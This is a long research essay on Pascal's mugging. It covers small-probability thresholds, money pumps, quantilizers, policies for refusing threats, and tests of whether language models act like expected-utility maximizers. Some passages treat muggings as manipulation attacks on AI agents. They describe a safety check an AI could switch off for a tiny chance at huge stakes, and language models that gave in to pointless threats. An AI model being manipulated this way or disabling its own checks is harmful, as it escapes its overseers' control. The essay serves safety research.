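The idea is older than expected utility theory. Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who devised the St. Petersburg game, proposed it as a solution in 1714, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, reasoning that sensible people ignore that risk. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chances of dying within a day, which he thought would worry nobody.

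Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that maximizing expected utility can make people very likely to end up poor and close to death for no good reason, as happens to Beckstead and Thomas's dying ticket-holder. His own threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row, but he thinks each person may choose a threshold within reason. The probability in Bostrom's mugging, one in 10 quadrillion, is below Monton's threshold by only a factor of five. Monton would also forbid choosing an option that is sure to turn out no better than another and might turn out worse, which would rule out choosing A over B in Kosonen's table. Kosonen quotes Monton's admission that he does not yet have a "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory".

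Kaj Sotala tried to derive the threshold instead of choosing it, in the LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015). Sotala starts from the premise that the long-run defense of expected utility works only for gambles that pay off often enough for results to approach the average. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10^100 happy lives, with a 10^-21 chance of doing so. Someone who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion and still have a 99.9999999998% chance of never seeing one succeed.

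Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability p when

(number of such deals in a lifetime) × p < 1.

In the post's example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three kinds of action:

| Action | Time needed | Chance of paying off | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Expected utility per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 333 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 10^-14 | about 3 × 10^-12 | 10^(Graham's number) |
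| C | 5 | 1/100 | 2 | 20 |

Graham's number is far larger than 3^^^^3. Ordinary expected utility favors B. Sotala's agent gives B a value of zero because B will almost certainly never pay off. Doing A for a lifetime is worth 2,000 and doing C is worth 4,000, so the agent chooses C.

The limit of 1 was a placeholder, and Sotala admitted not knowing what should replace it. Most drivers expect fewer than one serious crash in their lives, so under a limit of 1 they should ignore the risk and not wear seat belts. A lower limit would fix that, but one commenter objected that choosing it by hand only rules out the mugging by definition.

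The same commenter pointed out that the rule creates an abrupt jump. For someone who lives 80 years, a near-infinitely bad event that happens every 80.01 years on average is ignored, while one that happens every 79.99 years outweighs everything else in life. Another commenter considered discounting small probabilities gradually, but found that this only moves the jump, perhaps to events that happen once in 8,000 years, because the stakes overwhelm any partial discount. That commenter concluded that the agent needs a bounded utility function. I find this persuasive for any agent whose stakes have no limit, since every threshold creates such a jump.

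### Descriptions that empty the list

An agent that ignores improbable outcomes can't evaluate a choice if all of its outcomes are improbable. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some large N. N = 10,000 is large enough to cause the problem under Buffon's threshold. The player loses a dollar once in 10,002 games and wins $4,999.50 on average, so the game is obviously worth playing. But each result has a probability of one in 10,002, which is below the threshold, so the agent ignores them all.

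An agent like AIXI, which compares entire histories of actions and perceptions, would almost immediately start ignoring ordinary futures if it used a probability threshold. If it watches 50 fair coin tosses, each possible sequence has a probability of 2^-50, or about 9 × 10^-16. With a threshold of 10^-15, it would ignore every future in which it watches the tosses.

The agent could group outcomes that have the same utility. That works for the coin tosses if the agent doesn't care how they land, but not for Pruss's game, where every prize has a different value. Cutting off the tails works for both. In Pruss's game it removes little more than the worst and best results, and leaves the average at about $4,999.50.

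The grouping problem also affects ordinary risks. A commenter on Sotala's post imagined that an unhealthy diet adds a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases. An agent that considers the diseases one by one ignores them all and eats badly, even though, if the risks are independent, its chance of getting at least one is about 63%. It would eat well if it counted "some disease or other" as a single outcome. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) objects to excluding improbable states for the same reason, that an agent's choices would then depend on how someone describes the world.

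### Risks that add up

Even an agent with a sensible list can ignore a risk that is small in each decision but large across all of them. Suppose that its threshold is 10^-5 and that each of its decisions carries a 10^-6 risk of disaster, which a small precaution would remove. It skips the precaution every time. Over 10 million independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^-10 ≈ 99.995%.

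A person might never make 10 million comparable decisions, but 10,000 copies of a program that each make 1,000 a day will make that many in one day. Each copy follows its rule correctly and faces only a negligible risk.

Barrington notes that agents who exclude improbable states also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. Such an agent would pay nothing for a precaution that reduced the risk per decision from 10^-6 to 10^-12, even though this would cut the chance of disaster over the same 10 million decisions from 99.995% to 0.001%.

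A commenter on Sotala's post proposed a business that exploits this, the "Inverse Lottery". Ten thousand people take tickets. One of them, chosen at random, has to pay $20,000, and the rest get a dollar each. Anyone who ignores chances of one in 10,000 would treat a ticket as a free dollar. If 10,000 copies of one program take all the tickets, their owner will certainly lose $10,001.

Kosonen describes a similar problem in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Many defense systems could fire at it. Each has only a tiny chance of stopping it, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores that tiny chance and doesn't fire, to save the small cost, nothing stops the asteroid.

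A threshold can also rule out efforts to prevent real catastrophes. Kosonen uses estimates of how much a $10,000 donation could reduce the risk of human extinction: one in 33,000 trillion if spent on asteroid detection, one in 50 trillion on pandemic prevention, and one in 10 billion on AI safety. Monton's threshold would rule out only asteroid detection, while Buffon's or Condorcet's would rule out all three. The estimates are rough, but they show that the choice of threshold could determine which disasters a donor considers at all.

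The result again depends on what the agent deletes. An agent that cuts off the tails ignores a rare event only if the event is among the best or worst possible outcomes. If the agent thinks there is a large enough chance of something worse than extinction, it still counts extinction, however improbable extinction is.

### Paying for nothing

An agent that ignores small probabilities can also lose money through a series of trades, each of which it finds attractive. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson describes arguments in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew from the start which choices it would face.

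In Kosonen's example, an agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 2%. The agent holds a ticket that has a 98% chance of paying $1. In the other 2% of cases, a coin toss decides whether the agent wins $1 or loses $1 million. The loss has an overall probability of 1%, so the agent ignores it and values the ticket at $1.

However, if the coin toss becomes necessary, someone will offer to cancel it, so that the agent neither gains nor loses anything. By then the chance of losing $1 million will be 50%, so the agent knows that it will accept. It therefore expects the ticket to pay $1 in 98% of cases and nothing in the other 2%, a probability just high enough to count. This makes the ticket worth only 98 cents, so the agent would pay one cent to make sure that nobody offers to cancel the toss. It ends up with its original ticket and one cent less, when it could have had that ticket for free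 by refusing both trades.

The lost cent is less worrying than the risk the agent paid to keep, a possible loss of $1 million. It would make the same trade if the possible loss were a trillion dollars. An agent that cuts off the tails also makes this trade when the threshold is 1%. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, traces the problem to violations of the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it should still prefer the first when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Mixing lowers the original gambles' probabilities, so it can push the probability of a loss below the threshold and reverse the preference.

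A mugger could get around the threshold by splitting an incredible offer into believable stages. In a case Kosonen calls Discounter's Ruin, the threshold is just below 1%. A stranger offers a 1% chance of $10 and a 99% chance of losing a cent. If the agent wins, the stranger offers a 1% chance of $10,000 in return for risking the $10, then a 1% chance of $10 million in return for risking the $10,000, and so on. An agent that judges each offer separately accepts them all. After eight rounds, its chance of having won every time is 10^-16, which it would have rejected if the stranger had offered it in a single step.

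### Judging whole policies

The natural reply is to apply the threshold to everything the agent will do rather than to one decision at a time. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith both argue that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. If it faces 10 million decisions with a 10^-6 risk each, it should compare the policy of taking precautions with the policy of skipping them. Skipping them leads to disaster with a probability of 99.995%, which no threshold would exclude. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seat belt as a general commitment of this kind, which protects a driver against a lifetime risk of about one in 100. The post concludes that wearing a seat belt is no reason to make large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance.

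Evaluating whole policies also defeats the mugger who splits his offer into stages, because the agent can see at the start that accepting eight offers has a 10^-16 chance of success. It works less well against the money pump. The agent could save its cent by planning to refuse when someone offers to cancel the coin toss. But if the toss then became necessary, sticking to the plan would mean accepting a 50% chance of losing $1 million for a 50% chance of winning $1, when the agent could walk away without losing anything. Kosonen considers this untenable, and I agree, since a threshold is supposed to prevent bad gambles.

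It is also unclear which decisions should be grouped together. Sotala asked whether the relevant lifetime should be that of a person or of a whole species, since a gamble that almost always fails for one individual may succeed for somebody. Kosonen extends the question to everyone who faces similar choices, including future generations and possibly aliens. If an agent counts them all, whether it should act against an asteroid threatening Earth depends on how many distant planets face similar threats. The question is easier for software, because a company usually knows how many copies of a program it runs and can set the threshold for all of them together. To keep the total risk below 10^-5 over 10 million decisions, each copy would have to consider risks as small as about 10^-12.

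Kosonen argues that applying such a low threshold to each decision need not bring the mugging back. Even if a googolplex of people all paid the same mugger, the chance that any of them would get the promised reward would remain tiny, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. The chances add up only if they are independent. Stories about magic are mostly all true or all false, but one story about a hidden bomb or secret fortune can be true when the others are false. If a program talks to 10 million strangers, each with a separate story that has a 10^-16 probability of being true, the chance that at least one story is true is about one in a billion. Monton's threshold would not exclude that, so a policy of paying all of them could look attractive if the stakes were large enough.

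Another reply, Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, separates low objective chances, such as those of a lottery with known odds, from low subjective credences, which only measure how strongly someone believes something. It defends rounding down the credences because evidence is rarely precise enough to support a definite probability for something extremely unlikely. This would let an agent ignore the mugger while still taking a measured risk of 10^-6 seriously. The distinction suits people, who have no real basis for choosing between probabilities of 10^-16 and 10^-20. But an agent with a Solomonoff prior assigns an exact weight to every hypothesis, so its designer would have to specify which weights are unreliable.

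A third approach uses no fixed threshold. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that only has to avoid stochastically dominated options. An option is stochastically dominated if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The agent is also uncertain how much value the world will contain apart from the effects of its choice. Paying the mugger slightly raises the chance of an enormous total, but losing the five dollars can lower the chance of reaching some ordinary totals. In that case neither option dominates, so the agent may either pay or refuse, and a designer who wants it to refuse has to add another requirement. How small a probability must be before the agent may ignore it depends on the agent's probability distribution over the value of the rest of the world.

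Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that many objections apply only to the less plausible ways of ignoring small probabilities, and that the remaining ones are also problems for people who refuse to ignore any. The money pump is a fair example of a shared problem, since McGee's bets guarantee a loss for an agent with an unbounded utility function and no threshold. By this argument, an agent with a threshold is no less rational than one that pays the mugger, but its designer still has to deal with the accumulated risks.

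In the preprint *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan treats the mugging as a design problem for AI agents and recommends combining a threshold with bounded utility and well-calibrated priors. This makes sense because a bound limits the damage when a claim's probability rises just above the threshold. But if the bound is low enough to stop the mugger on its own, the threshold adds little benefit and still causes the problems described above.

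### Cutoffs in formal agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning have designed agents with related cutoffs, mostly to make them cautious. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described one in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability, meaning each model's probability given the evidence, and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability passes a set level, such as 99.9%. It then scores each policy by its expected reward under the remaining model in which that policy does worst, and chooses the policy with the highest score. It can also defer to a human mentor, which it does less and less often as it learns.

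The cutoff applies to a combined share, so the agent can never discard everything, unlike an agent with a threshold in Pruss's game. Dividing possibilities finely can still cause trouble. If the agent divided ordinary physics into 10^30 equally likely variants, a mugger's story with a probability of 10^-20 would rank above each of them.

In less contrived cases, the agent leaves such an improbable story off its list of models and ignores it. A promise would fail even if it were on the list, because the agent plans for the worst model there. Threats are more dangerous. Suppose that the agent keeps models covering all but a billionth of the total probability, and a stranger threatens to leave it with zero reward forever. If the threat has a probability of one in a million, the agent has to keep that model, and it then plans as though the threat were certain. It pays unless another model on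 its list makes paying equally bad, or a mentor steps in. The stranger doesn't need to name an enormous number, since rewards in this framework lie between 0 and 1. A more cautious agent is easier to threaten, because it has to keep less probable models on its list.

A chance constraint is a more common device. The agent maximizes its expected reward among policies that keep the probability of a specified failure below a limit, such as one in 10,000. If deaths appear only in the constraint, a threat to kill 3^^^^3 people has almost no effect, because refusing raises the probability of failure by perhaps 10^-20 and the number of victims doesn't affect the constraint. If the reward also counts lives without an upper bound, the mugging still works, because the constraint doesn't change how the agent compares the policies that satisfy it. The designer also has to apply the limit to the whole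 run, since a limit of 10^-6 on each step allows a 99.995% chance of failure over 10 million steps.

Other agents judge a policy by its worst results. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average result in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. An agent that maximizes it refuses Bostrom's mugger, because a 10^-16 chance of a huge reward falls outside the worst 5% of results. But it is more vulnerable to Yudkowsky's mugger, because the 3^^^^3 deaths fall within the worst 5%, and averaging over only those cases gives their probability 20 times the weight it has in an ordinary expected utility.

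Plain value at risk would resist both muggers. It is the result at the edge of the worst 5%, which a change of 10^-20 in the probabilities will almost never move. Because it depends only on the result at that edge, it doesn't measure how bad the results beyond it are. An agent that maximized it would treat a 4% chance of losing a building the same as a 4% chance of losing a city.

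## Weaker optimization and refusing to reward threats

An agent can refuse to give the mugger five dollars without changing its prior or utility function or ignoring tiny probabilities, as long as it doesn't always take the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-ranked portion of a set of ordinary actions, so even an action with an astronomical expected utility may have only a small chance of being chosen. Another kind of agent decides in advance not to pay people who threaten it, and doesn't reconsider when threatened.

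### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper, as a researcher at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Taylor was concerned with badly specified goals, such as that of a stock-trading program that maximizes its winnings and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It chooses in four steps:

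1. Start with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to q.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

When q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q gets closer to 0, the agent behaves more like a maximizer that considers only actions the base distribution allows.

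The last step scales up a total probability of q to a total of 1, so it multiplies each probability by 1/q. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves, no action can gain more than that:

probability of choosing an action ≤ its base probability / q.

Suppose people pay such a mugger one time in a million, and q is 0.01. A promise of 3^^^^3 lives moves paying to the top of the ranking. The agent keeps the top hundredth of the total probability, and paying makes up a millionth of the total, so the agent pays one time in 10,000. Promising more lives doesn't help the mugger, because paying is already at the top.

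The limit holds no matter how the agent produces its ranking. When expected utilities diverge, an agent that cuts the sum off at some program length gets an arbitrary ranking, but it still pays at most one time in 10,000.

Other ways of keeping an agent close to human behavior lack this limit. For example, an agent could choose the action with the highest value of

expected utility + λ × log(base probability),

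where λ sets how much it dislikes unusual actions. With λ at 1 and natural logarithms, a one-in-a-million action loses about 14 units of utility, so the mugger only has to promise more than that. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* warns that agents with mixed objectives like this tend to settle on one fixed action, whose hidden costs may be unlimited.

### What a quantilizer gives up

The limit also applies to good actions. If one ordinary action in a billion would cure a disease, an agent with q = 0.01 takes it at most one time in 10 million. Lowering q makes rare good actions more likely but weakens the protection by the same factor. At q = 10^-6, a large enough promise makes the agent pay every time.

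Taylor also proved a limit on costs that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and no other strategy with that guarantee has a higher expected utility. If people lose an average of $0.000005 to each mugger, the agent loses at most $0.0005 on average.

This guarantee can fail when the hidden effects of an action may be either enormously good or enormously bad. Rare benefits and rare harms might balance out in human behavior, but the top hundredth of actions could include the harms and leave out the benefits. Carey shows that only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case. The same problem arises for a designer who values lives without limit, so the theory can still be used to predict how often the agent will pay the mugger, but not how much value its choices put at risk.

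*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general reason to weaken optimization. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe, unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the reward. If the optimization is weak enough, some imperfect rewards specified with a modest number of bits still improve on present performance. The result concerns mistakes in the reward, though, and an agent can be mugged even if its reward counts lives exactly as its designer intended.

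Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel. A maximizer leaned forward until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better at the real task than maximizers in all three games. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 substantially outperformed plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, so most of the protection against flawed scores seems to have come from copying people. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could readily build.

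### When paying is ordinary

A base distribution drawn from human behavior can depend on the circumstances. If the sky opens, people will pay more often, so the agent may too. Unlike Pascal's Muggle, the agent can respond to such strong evidence without first overcoming a prior of 1/3^^^^3.

The protection disappears if people often do what the mugger asks. Suppose he wants the agent to forward an email, and people do this for one stranger in 20. That is more than q, so if his promise is large enough, forwarding the email can take up the whole top hundredth, and the agent will do it every time. The mugger chooses the demand, so he can look for something useful to him that people often do.

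The mugger can also divide an unusual demand into ordinary steps. Suppose there are 10 steps and people take each one independently with probability 0.01, so they complete all 10 with probability 10^-20. An agent that quantilizes each step separately, with q = 0.01, can make each step up to 100 times more likely, so it may complete all 10 with certainty. If it quantilizes the whole plan once, the probability is at most 10^-18. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and ranking whole plans requires a model of how people behave over a much longer period.

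Hypotheses the agent comes up with itself can still dominate its ranking of actions. If it suspects that typing QWERTYUIOP will save 3^^^^3 people, it probably won't type that, because people rarely do. But it may choose among ordinary actions based on equally absurd suspicions. Its behavior would then resemble a human's without being much more useful.

Quantilizing is a formal version of satisficing, in which an agent accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. A plain satisficer lacks the quantilizer's limit on how often it pays the mugger. Suppose it aims to save at least 100 lives in expectation. If its normal work would save 120, both working and paying are acceptable, and it chooses whichever it finds first. If its normal work would save only 90, paying may be the only acceptable option. A satisficer might also build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to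 reach almost any target. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution.

### The mugger's incentives

One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* objected that if someone takes such threats seriously, anyone could control them by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers. Once word got around, no acceptable outcomes would be left. This is a reason to judge the policy of paying as a whole, including the muggers it attracts, instead of judging each demand in isolation.

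In a simple example game, a mugger with no real powers can spend $1 worth of time to approach the agent and demand $5. He knows the agent's policy before deciding whether to approach.

| Agent's policy | Mugger's profit if he approaches | Mugger's choice | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4 | Approach | $5 |
| Never pay | −$1 | Stay away | Nothing |

If the agent pays with probability x, the mugger expects a profit of 5x − 1 dollars, so he approaches only if x is above one in five. The quantilizer that pays one time in 10,000 would bring in an average of $0.0005 per attempt, far less than the $1 each attempt costs him. An automated mugging might still be profitable if sending each message cost less than $0.0005.

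The policy has to be in place before the mugger decides whether to approach. Once he has approached, he has already spent his dollar, and refusing can no longer keep him away. An agent that calculates at that point may find that paying has higher expected utility than refusing, and a mugger who expects this will approach.

The game leaves out the 3^^^^3 lives. Suppose that a fraction f of potential muggers will approach whatever the policy is, that each has a probability p of carrying out the threat if the agent refuses, and that the agent values the victims' lives at N dollars. The policy of refusing is then better only if

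f × p × N < 5.

If f is one in a billion, it removes nine more digits from a number that is already four million digits shorter, so the agent adopts the policy of paying.

Paying could also lead to enormous harm, since a being with real powers might threaten more people because the agent pays. But this harm need not exactly cancel the harm threatened for refusing, and de Blanc's 2009 theorem already applies to whole policies. An agent with unbounded utility therefore can't rely on its own calculations to justify refusing. The designer has to either add refusal as a fixed rule or bound the utility function. Bounding it may stop the mugger without any policy on threats.

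Another argument for refusing is that paying the first mugger may leave the agent with nothing for a later one who has better evidence. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but an agent that refuses only for this reason would still pay a more convincing mugger.

### When refusing does harm

A policy of refusing can also do harm when threats are ordinary and real. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, whose rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she has wasted her money and he is worse off.

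Their alternative is to give Bob's AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what Bob cares about. The agent might care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on advertising. She can then threaten to burn the money, and Bob loses nothing if she does. In Pascal's mugging, a surrogate goal could make the threatened act harmless, but it wouldn't save the five dollars, because the agent must respond to the harmless threat exactly as it would to the original one.

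In preliminary experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some language models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong models, often gave in as much to pointless threats as to real ones. One of their examples of a pointless threat is to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A model that gives in to that threat may be responding to its wording rather than to any loss the model would suffer.

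### Jokes, offers and plain facts

In his original scenario, Yudkowsky imagined a philosopher who tries the mugging on an AI "for a joke" and might not want anything from it. A firm rule would still make the AI refuse, but the incentive argument would give it no reason to, because a policy of refusing doesn't deter someone who enjoys asking.

Offers are a more serious problem. A known policy of refusing protects people whom a mugger would threaten only to get money, because it removes his reason to threaten them. Refusing unverifiable offers also discourages fraud, but if the mugger honestly offers to save people who are already in danger, refusing leaves them to die, even when everyone responds to incentives. A policy of refusing only threats does not cover Bostrom's mugger, who has forgotten his gun and offers happy days instead.

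The LessWrong post *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal’s wager* applies the distinction to religion. It recommends responding to a god who offers heaven but ignoring one who threatens hell, because a god who could predict that threats would fail would have no reason to make them. One commenter doubted that the two cases differ much, since eternal bliss and eternal torment both outweigh every other consideration. Another pointed out that hell might be a fact about the universe instead of a threat, so there would be nobody to deter.

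The post also assumes that people can tell extortion from trade, which its commenters couldn't do reliably. One suggested that an extorter tries to make some outcomes worse for the victim than they would otherwise have been. A customer who threatens to break a market seller's legs does this, but one who just walks away from the stall doesn't. Another commenter argued that a social network that makes itself hard to leave mixes extortion and trade. A machine would need a more precise test, or a mugger could reword a forbidden threat as a permitted offer.

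Even a perfect test for extortion might not give the right answers. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two cases. In one, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children asks for pocket change, and in return will hand over the medicine if there is snow in Los Angeles at dawn a week later. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and pay the warlord, and expects many people would too. A ban on paying extorters would probably give the opposite answers, because the man is making an offer while the warlord is holding the medicine hostage.

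Kaczmarek instead proposes that an agent may ignore outcomes that are possible only on models of the world that it barely believes. The agent may then ignore the magic but not the snow, even if both are equally improbable. The distinction is appealing, but to apply it, an agent with a Solomonoff prior would first need a way to group its countless programs into models.

A policy toward muggers doesn't help in cases without a mugger. One commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* also doubted that claims a stranger can easily make change the probabilities much. Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" response applies even without a mugger because it doesn't rely on anyone's incentives, but an agent with a Solomonoff prior still can't use it.

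### Treating a mugging as an attack

Another suggestion, drawn from computer security, is that an AI should treat a Pascal's mugging as an attempt at unauthorized access. A message that can override everything else in the AI's calculations works like an administrator's password, and because Pascal's mugging is widely known, an AI open to it would have a password that is easy to guess. On this view, the AI should respond to the attack before it considers whether 3^^^^3 lives might really be at stake, as it would with a scam email that promises a fortune.

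This check avoids the difficulty with incentives, because it applies equally to a thief, a joker and someone who makes an offer. The size of the promise doesn't matter either, since the AI never multiplies it by anything. But the check has to be outside the AI's control. If the AI could decide by expected utility whether to keep the check running, it would switch it off for a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 people.

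The check also needs a way to recognize an attack. If it blocks every message about enormous stakes, it will block a physicist's warning about a dangerous experiment. If it blocks only strangers who demand money, a mugger can get past it by asking for something else. It could look for unverifiable claims that come with a demand, but this would miss any danger the AI comes up with on its own.

### The forbidden apples

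A stranger can mug someone without asking for anything. In one variant, Pascal walks through a park every day, past a tree with free apples worth $5 to him. A stranger says the apples are his and that he will create and kill 3^^^3 people if Pascal takes any. Leaving the apples alone seems more reasonable than paying a mugger $5, though it costs Pascal the same amount. This may be because people judge acts and omissions differently, whereas an expected-utility maximizer treats them alike if their consequences are the same.

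The incentive argument is weaker here. A mugger who collects $5 from everyone soon becomes rich, while this stranger gets only a tree with more apples on it. His motive is also harder to guess, so it is less clear that refusing would discourage him.

Quantilizing gives little protection either. People walk past fruit trees all the time, so leaving the apples has a high base probability, and a large enough threat can make the agent leave them every time. The same is true of more important prohibitions, so an AI may obey a stranger who forbids it to report a fault at a power station if people often fail to report such faults.

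A better policy for this case is to act as if the message had never arrived. Pascal takes an apple if he was going to take one, and otherwise walks on. The AI reports the fault if it would have done so anyway. The stranger then has no influence over either of them, but they would also ignore him if he were warning them that the apples were poisoned.

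## Whether language models compute expected utilities

Nearly every remedy so far assumes that a designer can change an agent's prior, utility function or decision rule. Today's most capable AI systems are language models, and their developers don't write any of these into them. Whether a mugger could exploit a language model depends on what the model learned in training, so answering that question partly requires experiments.

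### From predicting text to choosing

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it calculates a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities. If the only possible answers are A and B, with scores a and b, then

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

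If A leads by two points, its probability is 88%. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Training has two main stages. In the first, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a large collection of text. In the second, people or programs grade the model's answers or check whether it has completed a task, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded behavior more likely.

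AIXI calculates expected reward before every action. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust a language model's weights, but the finished model can run without it, and the model's code doesn't multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the scores of possible answers as utilities, but points out that the architecture doesn't guarantee that these utilities obey the usual axioms of rational choice, so researchers have to test whether they do.

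Several premises of Yudkowsky's original worry therefore no longer hold automatically. A language model has no list of every computable hypothesis with a minimum weight for each, which de Blanc's theorems require. It also has no explicit utility function that counts lives without limit. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could dismiss the mugger only if somebody programmed it to, but a language model has been trained on many conversations in which people dismiss absurd threats. After pretraining, it resembles the base distribution of a quantilizer, since it produces roughly what a person might have written.

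The premises of Pascal's mugging could still apply to language models. Training might produce a network that internally represents possible outcomes and picks the action it expects to lead to the best one, and nothing ensures that the value it places on lives would level off as the number of lives grows. A model that reasons step by step before answering can also write out a probability, multiply it by a payoff and act on the result.

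The third way is through the software around the model. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that language models aren't very agentic on their own but can behave like agents inside larger systems that carry out their plans. Such a system might ask the model for the probability and payoff of each option, multiply them, and take the option with the highest result. The code would then be calculating expected utility again, but with less reliable inputs. A model asked for the chance that a stranger controls the universe might well write 0.000001, which is vastly more than the 10^-4,000,000 in the original story. If it wrote 0 instead, the system would ignore the stranger whatever he promised.

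### Five hundred outcomes

The main evidence that language models have something like utility functions comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to answer A or B.

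Mazeika and colleagues asked each question 10 times in each order, because models sometimes favor whichever option comes first or second. A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs. By default, the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them, choosing the most informative pairs as they went.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. If outcome x has average utility μx and variance σx², and likewise for y, the probability of choosing x over y is

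Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of averages and variances predicts comparisons left out of the fitting, the choices are coherent enough for a single scale to describe them.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of these held-out choices. The same procedure predicted only 50.3% of the choices of a program that answered at random. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models were generally more coherent.

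Expected utility requires more than a coherent ranking of outcomes, because the distances between utilities matter once chance is involved. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 rank three outcomes in the same order as utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. But a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 1.5 on the first scale, which is more than the middle outcome's 1, and 0.75 on the second, which is less. In a Thurstonian model, the distances between utilities come from how consistently the language model prefers one outcome to another.

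Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the same distances also predict choices between gambles. They added lotteries to the list of options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and estimated each lottery's utility from the models' choices. They compared each estimate with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by probability. The gap shrank as models became more capable, including for lotteries whose odds the model had to supply itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates who might win.

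This agreement is striking because a model could choose consistently between a kayak and a horse without valuing gambles in this way. But it shows only that the models choose roughly as if they calculated expected utilities. A model could learn from text how attractive people find a 50% chance of $100 without calculating an average. Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could estimate the fitted utilities from the internal activity of larger models using simple statistical tools, which suggests that these models represent how good an outcome is. To calculate an expected utility, a model would also have to multiply that value by a probability.

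In a further test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Random choice among several paintings would pick that option much less often, but a strict maximizer would always pick it.

### How large the stakes were

None of the example outcomes is close to the scale of a Pascal's mugging. The largest sum of money is $500,000, and the worst event is the asteroid. The one lottery the paper quotes has even odds, whereas the odds in Bostrom's version of the mugging were one in 10 quadrillion.

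The method would also struggle to measure enormous stakes if someone included them. Suppose a model chose to save a million people over one person in all 20 trials, and did the same for 3^^^^3 people over one. The two sets of answers would be identical, even if the model valued every life equally. The study's fitted utilities lay between roughly −3 and 3, partly because a model can't choose an option more than 100% of the time. To find out how much more a model values the larger number, researchers would have to offer it a choice between a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 people and the certainty of saving a few.

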